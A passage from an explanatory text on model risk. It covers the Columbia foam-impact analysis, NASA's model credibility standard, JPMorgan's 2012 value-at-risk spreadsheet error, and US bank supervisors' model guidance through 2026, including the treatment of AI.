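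The engineers used much the same argument to doubt both predictions, and were right about the tiles but wrong about the leading edge. At the time they had no way to tell the two cases apart. The ice formula's warning turned out to be correct, but this does not show that they should have trusted it, because nobody had tested the formula with foam or with such a large object. The calculation left the question open, because outside a model's tested range an alarming result is weak evidence of danger, and a reason to discount it is not evidence of safety.

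With seven lives at stake, the open question was a good reason to look at the wing. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, the board also found that, even without clear pictures, the information available during the mission was adequate to determine the foam damage to both the tiles and the RCC. This seems right about the inputs, since the early estimates of size and speed proved remarkably accurate, but less fair about the engineers' tools. Finite-element programs could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this work because comparing their results with tests would take time. The board itself needed months of experiments to settle the matter, so a photograph was the faster check. Ham stopped the preparations for images on the seventh day of the flight. The board thought that the shuttle Atlantis might have been able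 to attempt a rescue if managers had established before that day that the damage could be catastrophic.

NASA still relied on Crater during the investigation, and one of its working groups wanted to use the impact tests to validate the model. The board took a more active role in the tests partly for this reason. It then recommended physics-based models, with damage thresholds that would trigger an inspection or repair in orbit. *Foam-on-Tile Damage Model* describes one later tool, which first determines whether the foam will damage the tile and only then calculates the shape of the hole. Engineers had valued Crater partly for its speed, and the new tool runs in less than a second, which removed one reason to use a formula beyond its limits.

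### NASA's standard for models

NASA also wrote general rules for its models, partly in response to the board's findings. It issued an interim version in December 2006 and the first full version in July 2008, then revised the rules in 2016 and March 2024. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), contains 43 requirements covering what people must do and report, and leaves the technical methods to each field.

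One step is to assess how critical the model is, which depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the model influences the decision. For Crater, the possible consequence was the loss of the crew. Its influence is harder to judge, because many managers had decided that the foam was harmless before they saw any analysis. But they relied on the engineers' results to close the question, so a careful assessor would rate the influence as high too.

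People then rate each factor in the model's credibility from 0 to 4. Level 0 means there is too little evidence, and each higher level requires stronger evidence. NASA used a single assessment until 2024, but now divides it into two parts. The first part covers the model's general capability and has five factors: the source of its data, verification, validation, technical review and management of its development. The second covers a particular set of results and has six factors: whether the model suits the proposed use, the source of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness, technical review and management of the analysis.

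Crater shows why the division is useful, since tests gave the model some support for small debris but almost none for the foam that hit Columbia. The scores below are illustrative, not NASA's own, and apply the levels loosely.

| Factor | Evidence in January 2003 | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Validation (capability) | Real ice and foam, but only small pieces and single tiles | 2 |
| Suitability for this use | Diameter three times the stated limit; volume 400 times that of the largest test piece | 0 |
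| Source of inputs | Size and speed estimated from film; point of impact unknown | 2 |
| Uncertainty | Several sizes and impact points, but no estimate of Crater's own error | 1 |
| Technical review of the analysis | Discussion within the team; no review by the experienced analysts | 1 |

Another assessor might move most of these scores by a level, but the zero is the hardest to dispute and the most important. Averaging the five scores would hide it, because the result, 1.2, suggests a weak model that might still offer some guidance. Good inputs and a thorough review would have raised the average without making Crater any more suitable for a block of foam 6 inches thick.

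NASA therefore requires analysts to give decision makers explicit caveats as well as scores, and to say when they have used a model beyond its limits. For Columbia, two sentences would have been enough: "Nobody has tested Crater on debris anywhere near this size, so we cannot use it to judge whether the tiles are safe. Our estimate for the leading edge comes from tests with small pieces of ice."

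Such a rule helps only if the caveat reaches the person who decides. Boeing disclosed on its slide that the foam was far outside the test database, and McCormack heard the same thing in person, but the caveat did not reach the next meeting. Requiring reports to state a model's limits would not have changed that unless someone had also insisted on hearing those limits before the managers reached a conclusion.

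NASA "highly" recommends the standard for models that support critical decisions, but it is compulsory only where the directives of a programme, project or office require it. Projects may also change its requirements with formal approval from a designated technical authority. The accident board had wanted this kind of authority to have its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, so that it could refuse such changes. NASA also publishes a companion handbook to help people apply the standard, which has included guidance on AI models since 2026.

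An outside reviewer can still check what a project has done. The standard includes a table where the project can record which of the 43 requirements it selected. The reviewer can compare the completed table with the analysts' report to see whether the analysts stated the model's limits, and then ask the decision makers what they were told.

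## JPMorgan's trading loss, 2012: a risk model run on spreadsheets

In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, was over its limit for trading risk. By the end of the month it had switched to a new risk model, its reported risk had fallen by about half, and the breach had ended. The unit ran the model on spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the wrong number. This was a failure of verification, as with the shear force at Sleipner, but nobody there was pressing for a low figure. At JPMorgan, the traders could keep their positions only if the risk figure came down or someone raised the limit.

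The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion in customer deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money was in highly rated bonds. The CIO also held the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit default swaps. These work rather like insurance, with the buyer paying a regular premium and the seller paying out if a named borrower defaults. The bank described the portfolio as partial protection against defaults on its own loans and bonds.

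In December 2011 senior managers told the CIO to shrink the portfolio so that the bank would need less capital under new rules. They also wanted to keep trading costs low and still be able to profit from unexpected bankruptcies. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014), the senior trader, Bruno Iksil, whom other traders called the London Whale, tried to reconcile these aims by buying more protection on risky companies and selling protection on safer ones to help pay for it. As a result, the portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt insured, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

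### Value at risk and the January breach

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. JPMorgan's limits used a share of 5%. If *L* is the loss on a given day, VaR is the amount for which

P(*L* > VaR) = 0.05,

so the loss should be larger on about one trading day in 20. A common way to estimate it is to take today's positions and work out what they would have gained or lost under the market movements of, say, each of the past 200 trading days. The analyst puts the 200 results in order, and the tenth-worst is roughly the VaR. The estimate depends on the recent past resembling the near future. It also gives no indication of how large the loss might be on the worst days. Banks still rely on VaR, although in the quarter of the American tariff announcements of April 2025 the largest US banks exceeded it more often than at any time since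 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

In January, Iksil's purchases pushed the CIO over its VaR limit for four days in a row, and also pushed the bank as a whole over its limit of $125 million (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). Under the bank's rules, a unit in breach had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless everyone who had set or accepted the limit approved an exception. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its new chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved one, raising the firm-wide limit to $140 million until the end of January. According to the request sent to Dimon, a new model was coming that would cut the CIO's VaR by about 44%.

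### A new model by the end of the month

The CIO began work on the new model in 2011 because people there thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk. They may have been right, and a better model can legitimately produce a lower risk figure. But approval became urgent once there was a danger of breaching the limit. The exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) include emails about the bank's VaR on 9 January, in which someone preferred the new model's figure of $70 million and added, "Hopefully we get this approved as we speak." In another email that month, someone advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR", the bank's model reviewers and its quantitative research group.

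In the last week of January, staff expected the new model to get final approval on Monday the 30th and to apply to the previous Friday's figures. "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday," one of them wrote. The approval came on time, and the model changed about two weeks after the first breach.

| CIO value at risk | Old model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2012, staff estimate | More than $115 million | About $76 million | About a third |
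| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million | 50% |
| Average for January to March 2012 | $129 million | $67 million | 48% |

The bank published the $67 million average with its preliminary results on 13 April. On 10 May it went back to the old model and replaced the figure with $129 million. Both figures covered the same positions, so the newer model had reported about half the risk. The traders added to those positions during February and March.

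### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

The model needed to know how much market prices had moved from one day to the next, in relative terms. The developer had intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new values. For a move from 100 to 110, that gives

(110 − 100) ÷ ((100 + 110) ÷ 2) = 10 ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5%.

The spreadsheet divided by the sum:

(110 − 100) ÷ (100 + 110) = 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8%.

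The average of two numbers is half their sum, so the second answer is always half the first. Suppose a portfolio loses $1 million for every 1% that a price rises, and a rise from 100 to 110 sets its VaR. The correct VaR is $9.5 million, but the spreadsheet would give $4.8 million.

An error that halves every result is hard to notice by reading the output. Bad days still look worse than good ones, the figures still rise when markets are turbulent, and no single cell stands out. The error is easy to find with a test case. Someone who typed in 100 and 110 would expect an answer close to 10%, the ordinary percentage change, and would see that the spreadsheet's answer of 4.8% was clearly wrong. This test takes less time than the hand calculation at Sleipner and requires no knowledge of credit derivatives.

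The error's share of the fall in VaR is less certain than popular accounts suggest. The bank's internal task force concluded that the error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility, which would by itself have halved VaR. But the bank had also changed its method. When it corrected the published figure, it returned to the old model and did not publish results from a repaired version of the new one, so the difference between $129 million and $67 million combines the effects of the error and the change in method. The 44% reduction promised to Dimon doesn't separate these effects either, because the people who forecast it may have used the same faulty formula.

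The error probably hid a breach of a limit at a time when the traders could still have cut the portfolio at much lower cost. It did not hide the $6.2 billion loss that the portfolio had reached by December. Even the old model's $132 million was an estimate for one day, and the final loss was 47 times larger because it built up over most of a year.

Backtesting, which compares the VaR with later losses, might have exposed the problem within weeks. If daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed a VaR set at half its proper value on about 20% of days instead of 5%. In the two months after the switch, that would mean about nine days instead of two. But backtesting needs honest loss figures, and the traders were not supplying them. Credit default swaps have no single market price, only a range between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, and from January the traders increasingly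 valued their positions at the end of the range more favourable to them. On 20 March they reported a year-to-date loss of $275 million, but according to an internal email, the "lag" in the reported figures was a further $600 million to $800 million. On 10 April they first reported a daily loss of $5.7 million, then changed it to $394.7 million. The second figure is six times the new model's VaR for late January and three times the old model's.

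### What else was wrong with the model

Staff operated the model by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, which could put a wrong or outdated number into any day's calculation. The wrong divisor was a separate fault in the formula, and it distorted the result every day, however carefully they copied. Fortune (2013) combined the two when it summarized the bank's findings as an overworked employee in London copying and pasting the wrong figures into a spreadsheet. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, separate them. They examined 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures and classified 35, the largest group, as errors of formula or logic. They treat JPMorgan's manual copying, along with the pressure for approval and the shortage of resources, as a condition that surrounded the error.

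Copying mistakes and formula errors need different remedies. Automating the data transfer would have prevented copying mistakes, but it would have carried the wrong formula into the new system unless somebody tested it. Testing the formula would not have stopped an employee from pasting the wrong day's prices into a spreadsheet.

The developer was an accomplished mathematician who had never built a VaR model before. He asked for more help, but the bank's task force found that he did not get enough. Inexperience makes mistakes more likely, but experienced developers also write wrong formulas, which is why banks have reviewers. The reporting line seems the more serious weakness. The developer worked for the CIO and reported to one of the managers responsible for the portfolio, so the unit whose risk was being measured controlled the person building the model.

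JPMorgan's reviewers, who belonged to a separate Model Review Group, noticed that the calculation was done manually in spreadsheets and described the process as "error prone". They approved it anyway, with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation, which the CIO did not do. According to the task force, the reviewers had no good reason to think the CIO could do so in the time allowed, and neither they nor the CIO's own risk managers checked whether it had. The reviewers also asked for only limited backtesting and did not look closely enough at the results.

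It is harder to say how much the pressure on the reviewers mattered. The emails show that people in the CIO tried to get the model approved quickly. The task force found "some evidence" that the reviewers had sped up their work as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems. It did not find that anyone had ordered them to approve the model. Even if such pressure doesn't change a reviewer's opinion of the mathematics, it can lead the reviewer to approve a model and leave for later a fault that should have delayed approval.

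### A much larger estimate

The bank also measured the portfolio's risk with its Comprehensive Risk Measure, developed for new international capital rules. This estimated the one-year loss that the portfolio had only a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding. In late February, the estimate was $6.3 billion. When Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, received the result, he wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage" because they were two or three times higher than before.

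The bank's head of model risk replied in March that the increase came from about $33 billion of additional positions the traders had taken on between January and February, and that Weiland's own staff had confirmed the change. The traders disputed his reasoning. According to an internal email that month about the CIO's priorities, the unit would be unable to defend its positions if it really had to reduce the portfolio, and so "We need to win on the methodology".

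The estimate was very close to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion, but partly by luck. The measure gave a figure for an extremely unlikely year, not a forecast, and much of the loss occurred because other investors learned what JPMorgan held and traded against it. As with the ice formula that gave the right warning about Columbia's wing, the outcome is not evidence that the number deserved to be trusted in advance. Weiland's reaction was poor regardless of the outcome, because a risk estimate that has doubled or tripled should be investigated, and his own staff could have told him within days what had changed.

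Staff were quick to doubt the measure that had risen, but VaR, which had fallen by half, went into official use. Both changes were surprising, but only the fall in VaR came from an error.

The CIO had other warnings. By the Senate subcommittee's count, it broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Zeissler and colleagues found that managers took notice of only one of these limits, which capped the loss the portfolio would suffer if the cost of insuring every borrower rose by a tenth. When Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, learned on 23 March that the portfolio had exceeded this limit, she ordered the traders to stop.

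### The bank's account and the Senate's

Most of what is known about the spreadsheets comes from the task force JPMorgan set up in May 2012. In July, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) listed interviews, emails, trading records, valuations and risk measures among the material its investigators had used, and described the CIO's judgement and execution in the first quarter as "poor". The 130-page final report followed in January 2013. An outsider could not easily have found the wrong divisor, but the investigators could open the model, question the people who had built and reviewed it, and work out what each formula did.

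The task force members were also employees examining their own employer. Their leader, Michael Cavanagh, was a senior executive of the bank, and board members carried out a second review, of the board's own conduct. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Fortune that the only reason to do a review this way was to avoid finding anything unduly damaging. The magazine noted that much of the blame fell on junior staff or on executives who had already left.

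This criticism gives little reason to doubt the formula error, which was embarrassing and which the bank had no obvious reason to invent. It gives more reason to question how much importance the error deserves, because a broken spreadsheet and an unsupported developer are a more comfortable explanation for senior managers than a portfolio that tripled in size while they were supposed to be shrinking it.

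The Senate subcommittee investigated from outside the bank. Its Democratic and Republican staff wrote a joint report of about 300 pages and released some 600 pages of exhibits, and senators questioned Drew, Weiland, Cavanagh and the bank's regulators in public. Anyone can use these documents to compare the bank's explanations with what its staff had written at the time. For example, JPMorgan's task force said the bank had generally intended the Synthetic Credit Portfolio to offset its credit risk, but a report by the bank's own auditors, included in the exhibits, described the CIO's credit trading as "proprietary position strategies", meaning trading for the bank's own profit.

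The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also had incomplete evidence. Iksil and the other London traders declined to be interviewed, and it could not subpoena them. Emails show that people expected the new model to end the breach and wanted it approved for that reason, but not what the reviewers would have done with another month. The senators' staff also depended largely on the bank to learn how the model worked. Neither investigation found that anyone had deliberately put the wrong divisor into the spreadsheet. The two accounts are therefore more compatible than their tone suggests. People wanted a lower number, and an accidental error helped to give them one, which may be why they didn't question it.

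### Who paid

JPMorgan settled with five regulators in September and October 2013 for about $1.02 billion in total, and admitted wrongdoing in some of the settlements.

| Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | $300 million |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | £137.6 million (about $220 million) |
| US Federal Reserve | $200 million |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | $200 million |
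| US Commodity Futures Trading Commission | $100 million |

Drew retired in May 2012. In July the bank fired Iksil and two of the managers above him, Javier Martin-Artajo and Achilles Macris, and suspended the junior trader Julien Grout, who then resigned. The bank also restated its first-quarter results, cutting after-tax profit by $459 million, because it had found that the traders had not valued their positions in good faith. US prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout in August 2013 with hiding losses. Iksil had agreed to cooperate and was never charged. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2017, when they decided they could no longer rely on his testimony.

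Dimon kept his job. In a statement reported by ABF Journal (2013), the bank said that as chief executive he "bears ultimate responsibility" for the failures behind the losses, and the board halved his pay, from $23 million for 2011 to $11.5 million for 2012. None of the criminal charges concerned the risk model. Responsibility for the model was spread among the developer, the CIO's risk managers, the reviewers and a chief risk officer who took over in the month of its approval. Early in 2012 the CIO also appointed its own new risk chief, who was still learning the job while the traders were building the portfolio. None of these people was clearly the model's owner, accountable for explaining why its risk figure had halved.

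### Which part of the review failed

JPMorgan already had an independent review of its models. The Model Review Group was outside the CIO, and its members were competent enough to identify the manual spreadsheets as a danger. American bank supervisors had also issued guidance on model risk in April 2011, nine months before the approval, that called for effective challenge from reviewers.

The reviewers apparently did not test the working spreadsheets as thoroughly as they examined the method. A reviewer who reads a description of the formula will approve "divide by the average", because that is correct. The error becomes visible only when someone enters known numbers into the file that staff will use every day. Sleipner's reviewers similarly never tested the shear force.

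The approval also took effect before the CIO had met the conditions attached to it. Once the unit was using the model and was no longer in breach, it had little reason to hurry with the automation, and the reviewers had given up their only means of making it hurry. They could have withheld approval until the work was complete, or set an expiry date after which the old model would return automatically.

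The most useful check would have been to have someone explain the difference between the two models' results. In the last week of January, staff had both figures in the same email, more than $115 million and about $76 million, for the same positions on the same day. A reviewer could have changed one part of the old model at a time and recorded how much each change lowered the result. The step that measured price movements would have stood out because it would have unintentionally halved the result. Until the difference was explained, the bank could have applied its limit to the higher figure. This kind of comparison is needed more than once. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reproduces a news report that by April 2013 the bank was on at least its fourth VaR model for the portfolio since January 2012. A fall in reported risk from one quarter to the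 next could therefore have come from a change in the model instead of the trades.

It is impossible to know whether a correct figure would have prevented the loss. Managers had already raised one limit and were ignoring others, and they might have treated a longer VaR breach the same way. But Drew halted the trading within a day of learning about a breach that she took seriously. If the VaR had still been above its limit when Dimon's exception ran out on 31 January, she or Dimon would have had to make that decision about seven weeks earlier, before most of the portfolio's growth.

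## How United States bank supervisors have regulated models, 1997 to 2026

JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty risk model in January 2012, under federal guidance less than a year old. Over about 15 years, American bank supervisors had widened what they expected of banks that rely on models. Their guidance first covered trading-risk models and credit scores, then model validation in general, and in 2011 every stage from a model's design to its retirement. In April 2026 they replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, looser text that does not cover simple spreadsheet calculations or the newest kinds of AI.

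Three federal agencies supervise how banks use models: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their examiners inspect banks and criticize practices they consider unsafe. Most of what the agencies have issued on models is guidance, which describes sound practice but lacks the force of law. An exception is the backtesting of trading models, where a bank that does badly has to hold more capital.

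### Counting the days when losses exceed the estimate

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from the major economies, agreed to let banks use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate the capital they needed for trading risks. A bank that understated its VaR would need less capital, so the committee added a test.

The bank compares its result on each trading day with the VaR for that day. The test uses a VaR that losses should exceed on only 1% of days, a stricter level than the 5% in JPMorgan's internal limits. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound model should produce

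250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions.

Chance alone will produce more than that in some years. If one day's result has no bearing on the next, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A sound model therefore has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years.

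The committee divided the possible results into three zones. A bank's capital depends on its VaR times a multiplier, which normally rises with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 1% of days | Chance if they exceed it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
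| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.025% | 3.0% |

The last column shows that a model still has a 44% chance of a green result when losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of these models but also penalize more sound ones. The yellow zone is a compromise, in which supervisors are supposed to find out why the exceptions occurred.

Large errors are much easier to catch. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model that reports half the correct VaR, as JPMorgan's probably did, will have about 31 exceptions a year and reach its fifth in roughly two months.

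The calculation assumes that days are independent, but turbulent days tend to cluster, so even a reasonable model can have several exceptions in one bad month. The test also ignores the size of each exception, so a loss one dollar above the VaR counts the same as a loss ten times the VaR.

### From credit scores to every model

Few other models produce a result that people can check every day. A model that predicts a bank's total loan losses for the year allows one comparison with actual losses each year, so 250 comparisons would take 250 years. Supervisors therefore had to look at how people built and used such models.

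The OCC started with credit scoring, which uses a statistical formula to rank applicants by their risk of default. Its 1997 bulletin gave examiners guidance on these formulas, with an appendix on sound lending and legal compliance. In May 2000 the OCC issued broader guidance on model risk, which concentrated on validation. The 1997 bulletin stayed in place until the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew it along with the 2011 guidance.

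On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It expanded earlier guidance on validation to cover model development, use and governance. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, a bank had to guard against fundamental errors in a model and against people misusing it or misunderstanding its limits, whether the bank had built the model or bought it.

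The financial crisis was fresh in supervisors' minds. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that before 2008 banks trusted models that underestimated how many losses would occur together in a crisis, and that too few people were independent enough to challenge them.

### The three parts of validation

Bank supervisors use "validation" more broadly than engineers do, to include verification. SR 11-7 divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

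Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design and the evidence behind it. They might ask why the bank assumes that borrowers default independently, and whether the 2% comes from borrowers like its current ones. They can do this before the bank starts using the model.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what then happened. If a model predicts 20 defaults in a year and there are 35, the reviewer can calculate that, if the model were correct, that many defaults would occur less than once in 500 years. Either the default rate is wrong or borrowers are defaulting together. Backtesting is one form of outcomes analysis, and it should use data that the developers did not use to build the model.

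In ongoing monitoring, staff check that they are still running the model properly and that it still suits the bank's business. The bank may have started lending to self-employed people, for example, or house prices may have fallen. Staff can also compare the model's results with those of an alternative model, a comparison supervisors call benchmarking. Anyone who wants to use the model outside its original scope should first check that it is valid for the new use. Nobody had done this for Crater when engineers applied it to a large block of foam.

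A bank needs all three parts because each can miss what another finds. If all the borrowers depend on one employer, outcomes analysis cannot reveal the danger until the employer closes, but a reviewer who questions the assumption that borrowers default independently can spot it on the first day. The Federal Reserve similarly observed that loss estimates tend to become too optimistic in good times, when the available data contain few bad years.

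### Inventories, materiality and effective challenge

SR 11-7 told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, because reviewers can check only the models they know about. Retired models belong on the list because a bank may need them again, as JPMorgan did when it went back to its old VaR model.

The inventory also helps a bank decide where to spend its reviewers' time. The Federal Reserve's current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), bases a model's materiality on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and staff can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is the kind of decision the model supports. The same loan formula is more material when a bank uses it to set capital than when it uses it to choose who receives a brochure. Materiality is separate from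 inherent risk, which comes from factors such as complexity, weak data and the number of assumptions. A simple formula that guides decisions about a $10 billion portfolio may therefore need more attention than a complex one that hardly anybody uses.

Supervisors also want people to review models as a group. Ten models that each seem safe may all rely on the same house-price forecast, and an error in it would make all ten wrong at once.

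Reviews accomplish little if nobody has to act on them. The central idea in SR 11-7 is therefore effective challenge, which depends on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** The reviewers should gain nothing from approving the model. SR 11-7 generally expected validators to be people who neither built nor used it.
- **Competence.** They must understand the model well enough to find its faults.
- **Influence.** They need enough authority to make the developers and users respond.

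JPMorgan's reviewers met the second condition but gave up most of their influence by approving the model too early.

Even good reviewers cannot remove all the risk from a model, so the OCC (2011) advised banks to limit their use of models, monitor the models' performance, and also use other analysis and information.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but applies to fewer tools and is less demanding of banks.

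| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Simple spreadsheet arithmetic | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
| Rule-based software with no such theory behind it | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
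| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Kinds of harm | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
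| Failure to follow it | Banks should meet "supervisory expectations" | No criticism for this alone |

The word "complex" and the exclusion of simple arithmetic matter most for everyday tools. JPMorgan's VaR model would probably still count as a model, because it applies statistical theory even in a spreadsheet. But the step that went wrong was a division, and a bank could decide that a separate workbook that only prepares figures for a model is simple arithmetic. The town finance officer's calculation of care costs would almost certainly not count as a model.

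Deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same inputs, falls outside the definition if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a program that blocks every transfer above a fixed amount. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy, suggests that the definition may also leave out some machine-learning techniques that banks use to sort customers into groups. But the agencies say their principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so banks may disagree about whether these techniques are covered.

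The great majority of American banks have less than $30 billion in assets. The $30 billion threshold is flexible, and the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model each year.

The three conditions for effective challenge have also changed slightly. They are now expertise, independence and organizational standing. "Independence" replaces "incentives", although the agencies still warn about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who review them. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". A separate department can indeed do a poor review, but an outsider can see from an organization chart whom a reviewer works for more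 easily than they can judge how rigorous the review was.

SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This changes less than it may seem to, because regulations in force since 2021, cited in a footnote, already stopped examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. According to the same footnote, the agencies may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. An examiner who finds an untested model must therefore explain why leaving it untested is dangerous, rather than simply point to the guidance.

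SR 11-7's status had been in dispute. GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. American Banker's contributor takes this to mean that SR 11-7 carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". GAO's finding was narrower and did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks, but it suggests that the line between advice and regulation was less clear than the word "guidance" implied.

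### The arguments for and against

The best argument for the change is that reviewers' time is limited. Suppose a bank has 500 models and 20 reviewers who each work 200 days a year. If they divide their 4,000 days equally among the models, each model gets eight days. If they spend half their time on the 50 most material models, each of those gets 40 days and the others still get more than four. Reviewers who hold every model to the same standard can easily end up completing a form for each one without testing any of them thoroughly.

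Many people in the industry seem to agree. CRA reports that some model-risk specialists were relieved by the stronger emphasis on materiality, and many welcome the chance to concentrate on models behind important decisions. American Banker's contributor criticizes the new guidance overall but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models was slowing careful use of them. CRA and IBM Promontory, another consultancy, sell advice on the new guidance, so they have some interest in presenting the change as important. IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management* attributes the change to technological change and "industry friction", but finds that the new guidance largely preserves the old principles.

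The case against the new definition is that banks may now leave out tools that still carry risk, as CRA points out. A wrong sum in a simple workbook can cost a bank as much as a wrong exponent in a complex model, and people are less likely to look for it. The agencies tell banks to apply suitable controls to tools outside the guidance, but let each bank choose them.

Under SR 26-2, a bank that classes a model as immaterial should still identify it and watch for changes that might make it material. This does not apply to tools that fall outside the definition of "model", so a workbook that begins as one analyst's rough estimate may end up supporting a large portfolio without being reviewed. Banks could avoid this by keeping a simple list of every calculation that affects an important decision and applying the definition afterwards. CRA similarly recommends that international banks keep a single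 inventory of all models and AI uses, which they can match to each country's rules.

SR 26-2 also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example if the business need is urgent. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. CRA advises banks to do this rarely and to set a deadline for finishing the validation. Without one, staff may never finish it, as happened at JPMorgan.

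Banks should understand the design, development data and performance of the models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. CRA considers this arguably the most consequential part of the guidance. A large bank can build its own benchmark model and compare results, but a small bank has little power to make a vendor explain its model.

### The missing request for information on AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for evidence and often comes before new rules. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued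 it by early December 2026.

The exclusion affected some tools more than others. SR 11-7 required a model's output to be quantitative, so a system that drafts letters to customers would not clearly have counted as a model even then. A generative system that estimates a borrower's chance of default would have counted, but banks can now use one for the same task as a traditional credit model without treating it as a model under the current guidance.

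Supervisors have paid attention to AI in the meantime. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other top regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

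The OCC then filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI in general. In the framework, the OCC (2026) proposes making controls stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase, and giving less weight to the system's technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

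This sorts tools better than the definition in SR 26-2, which uses complexity to help decide whether something is a model. A short program with permission to move money could fall outside the guidance on models and still be among the riskiest tools in the bank.

The framework comes from only one of the three agencies, the OCC. It creates no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The OCC suggests that banks borrow from model risk management but adapt it, because generative systems can give different answers to the same question and vendors may update them continuously.

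In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that the policies could hamper oversight of AI-related risks. A contributor to American Banker asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical operations.

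### The British and Canadian rules

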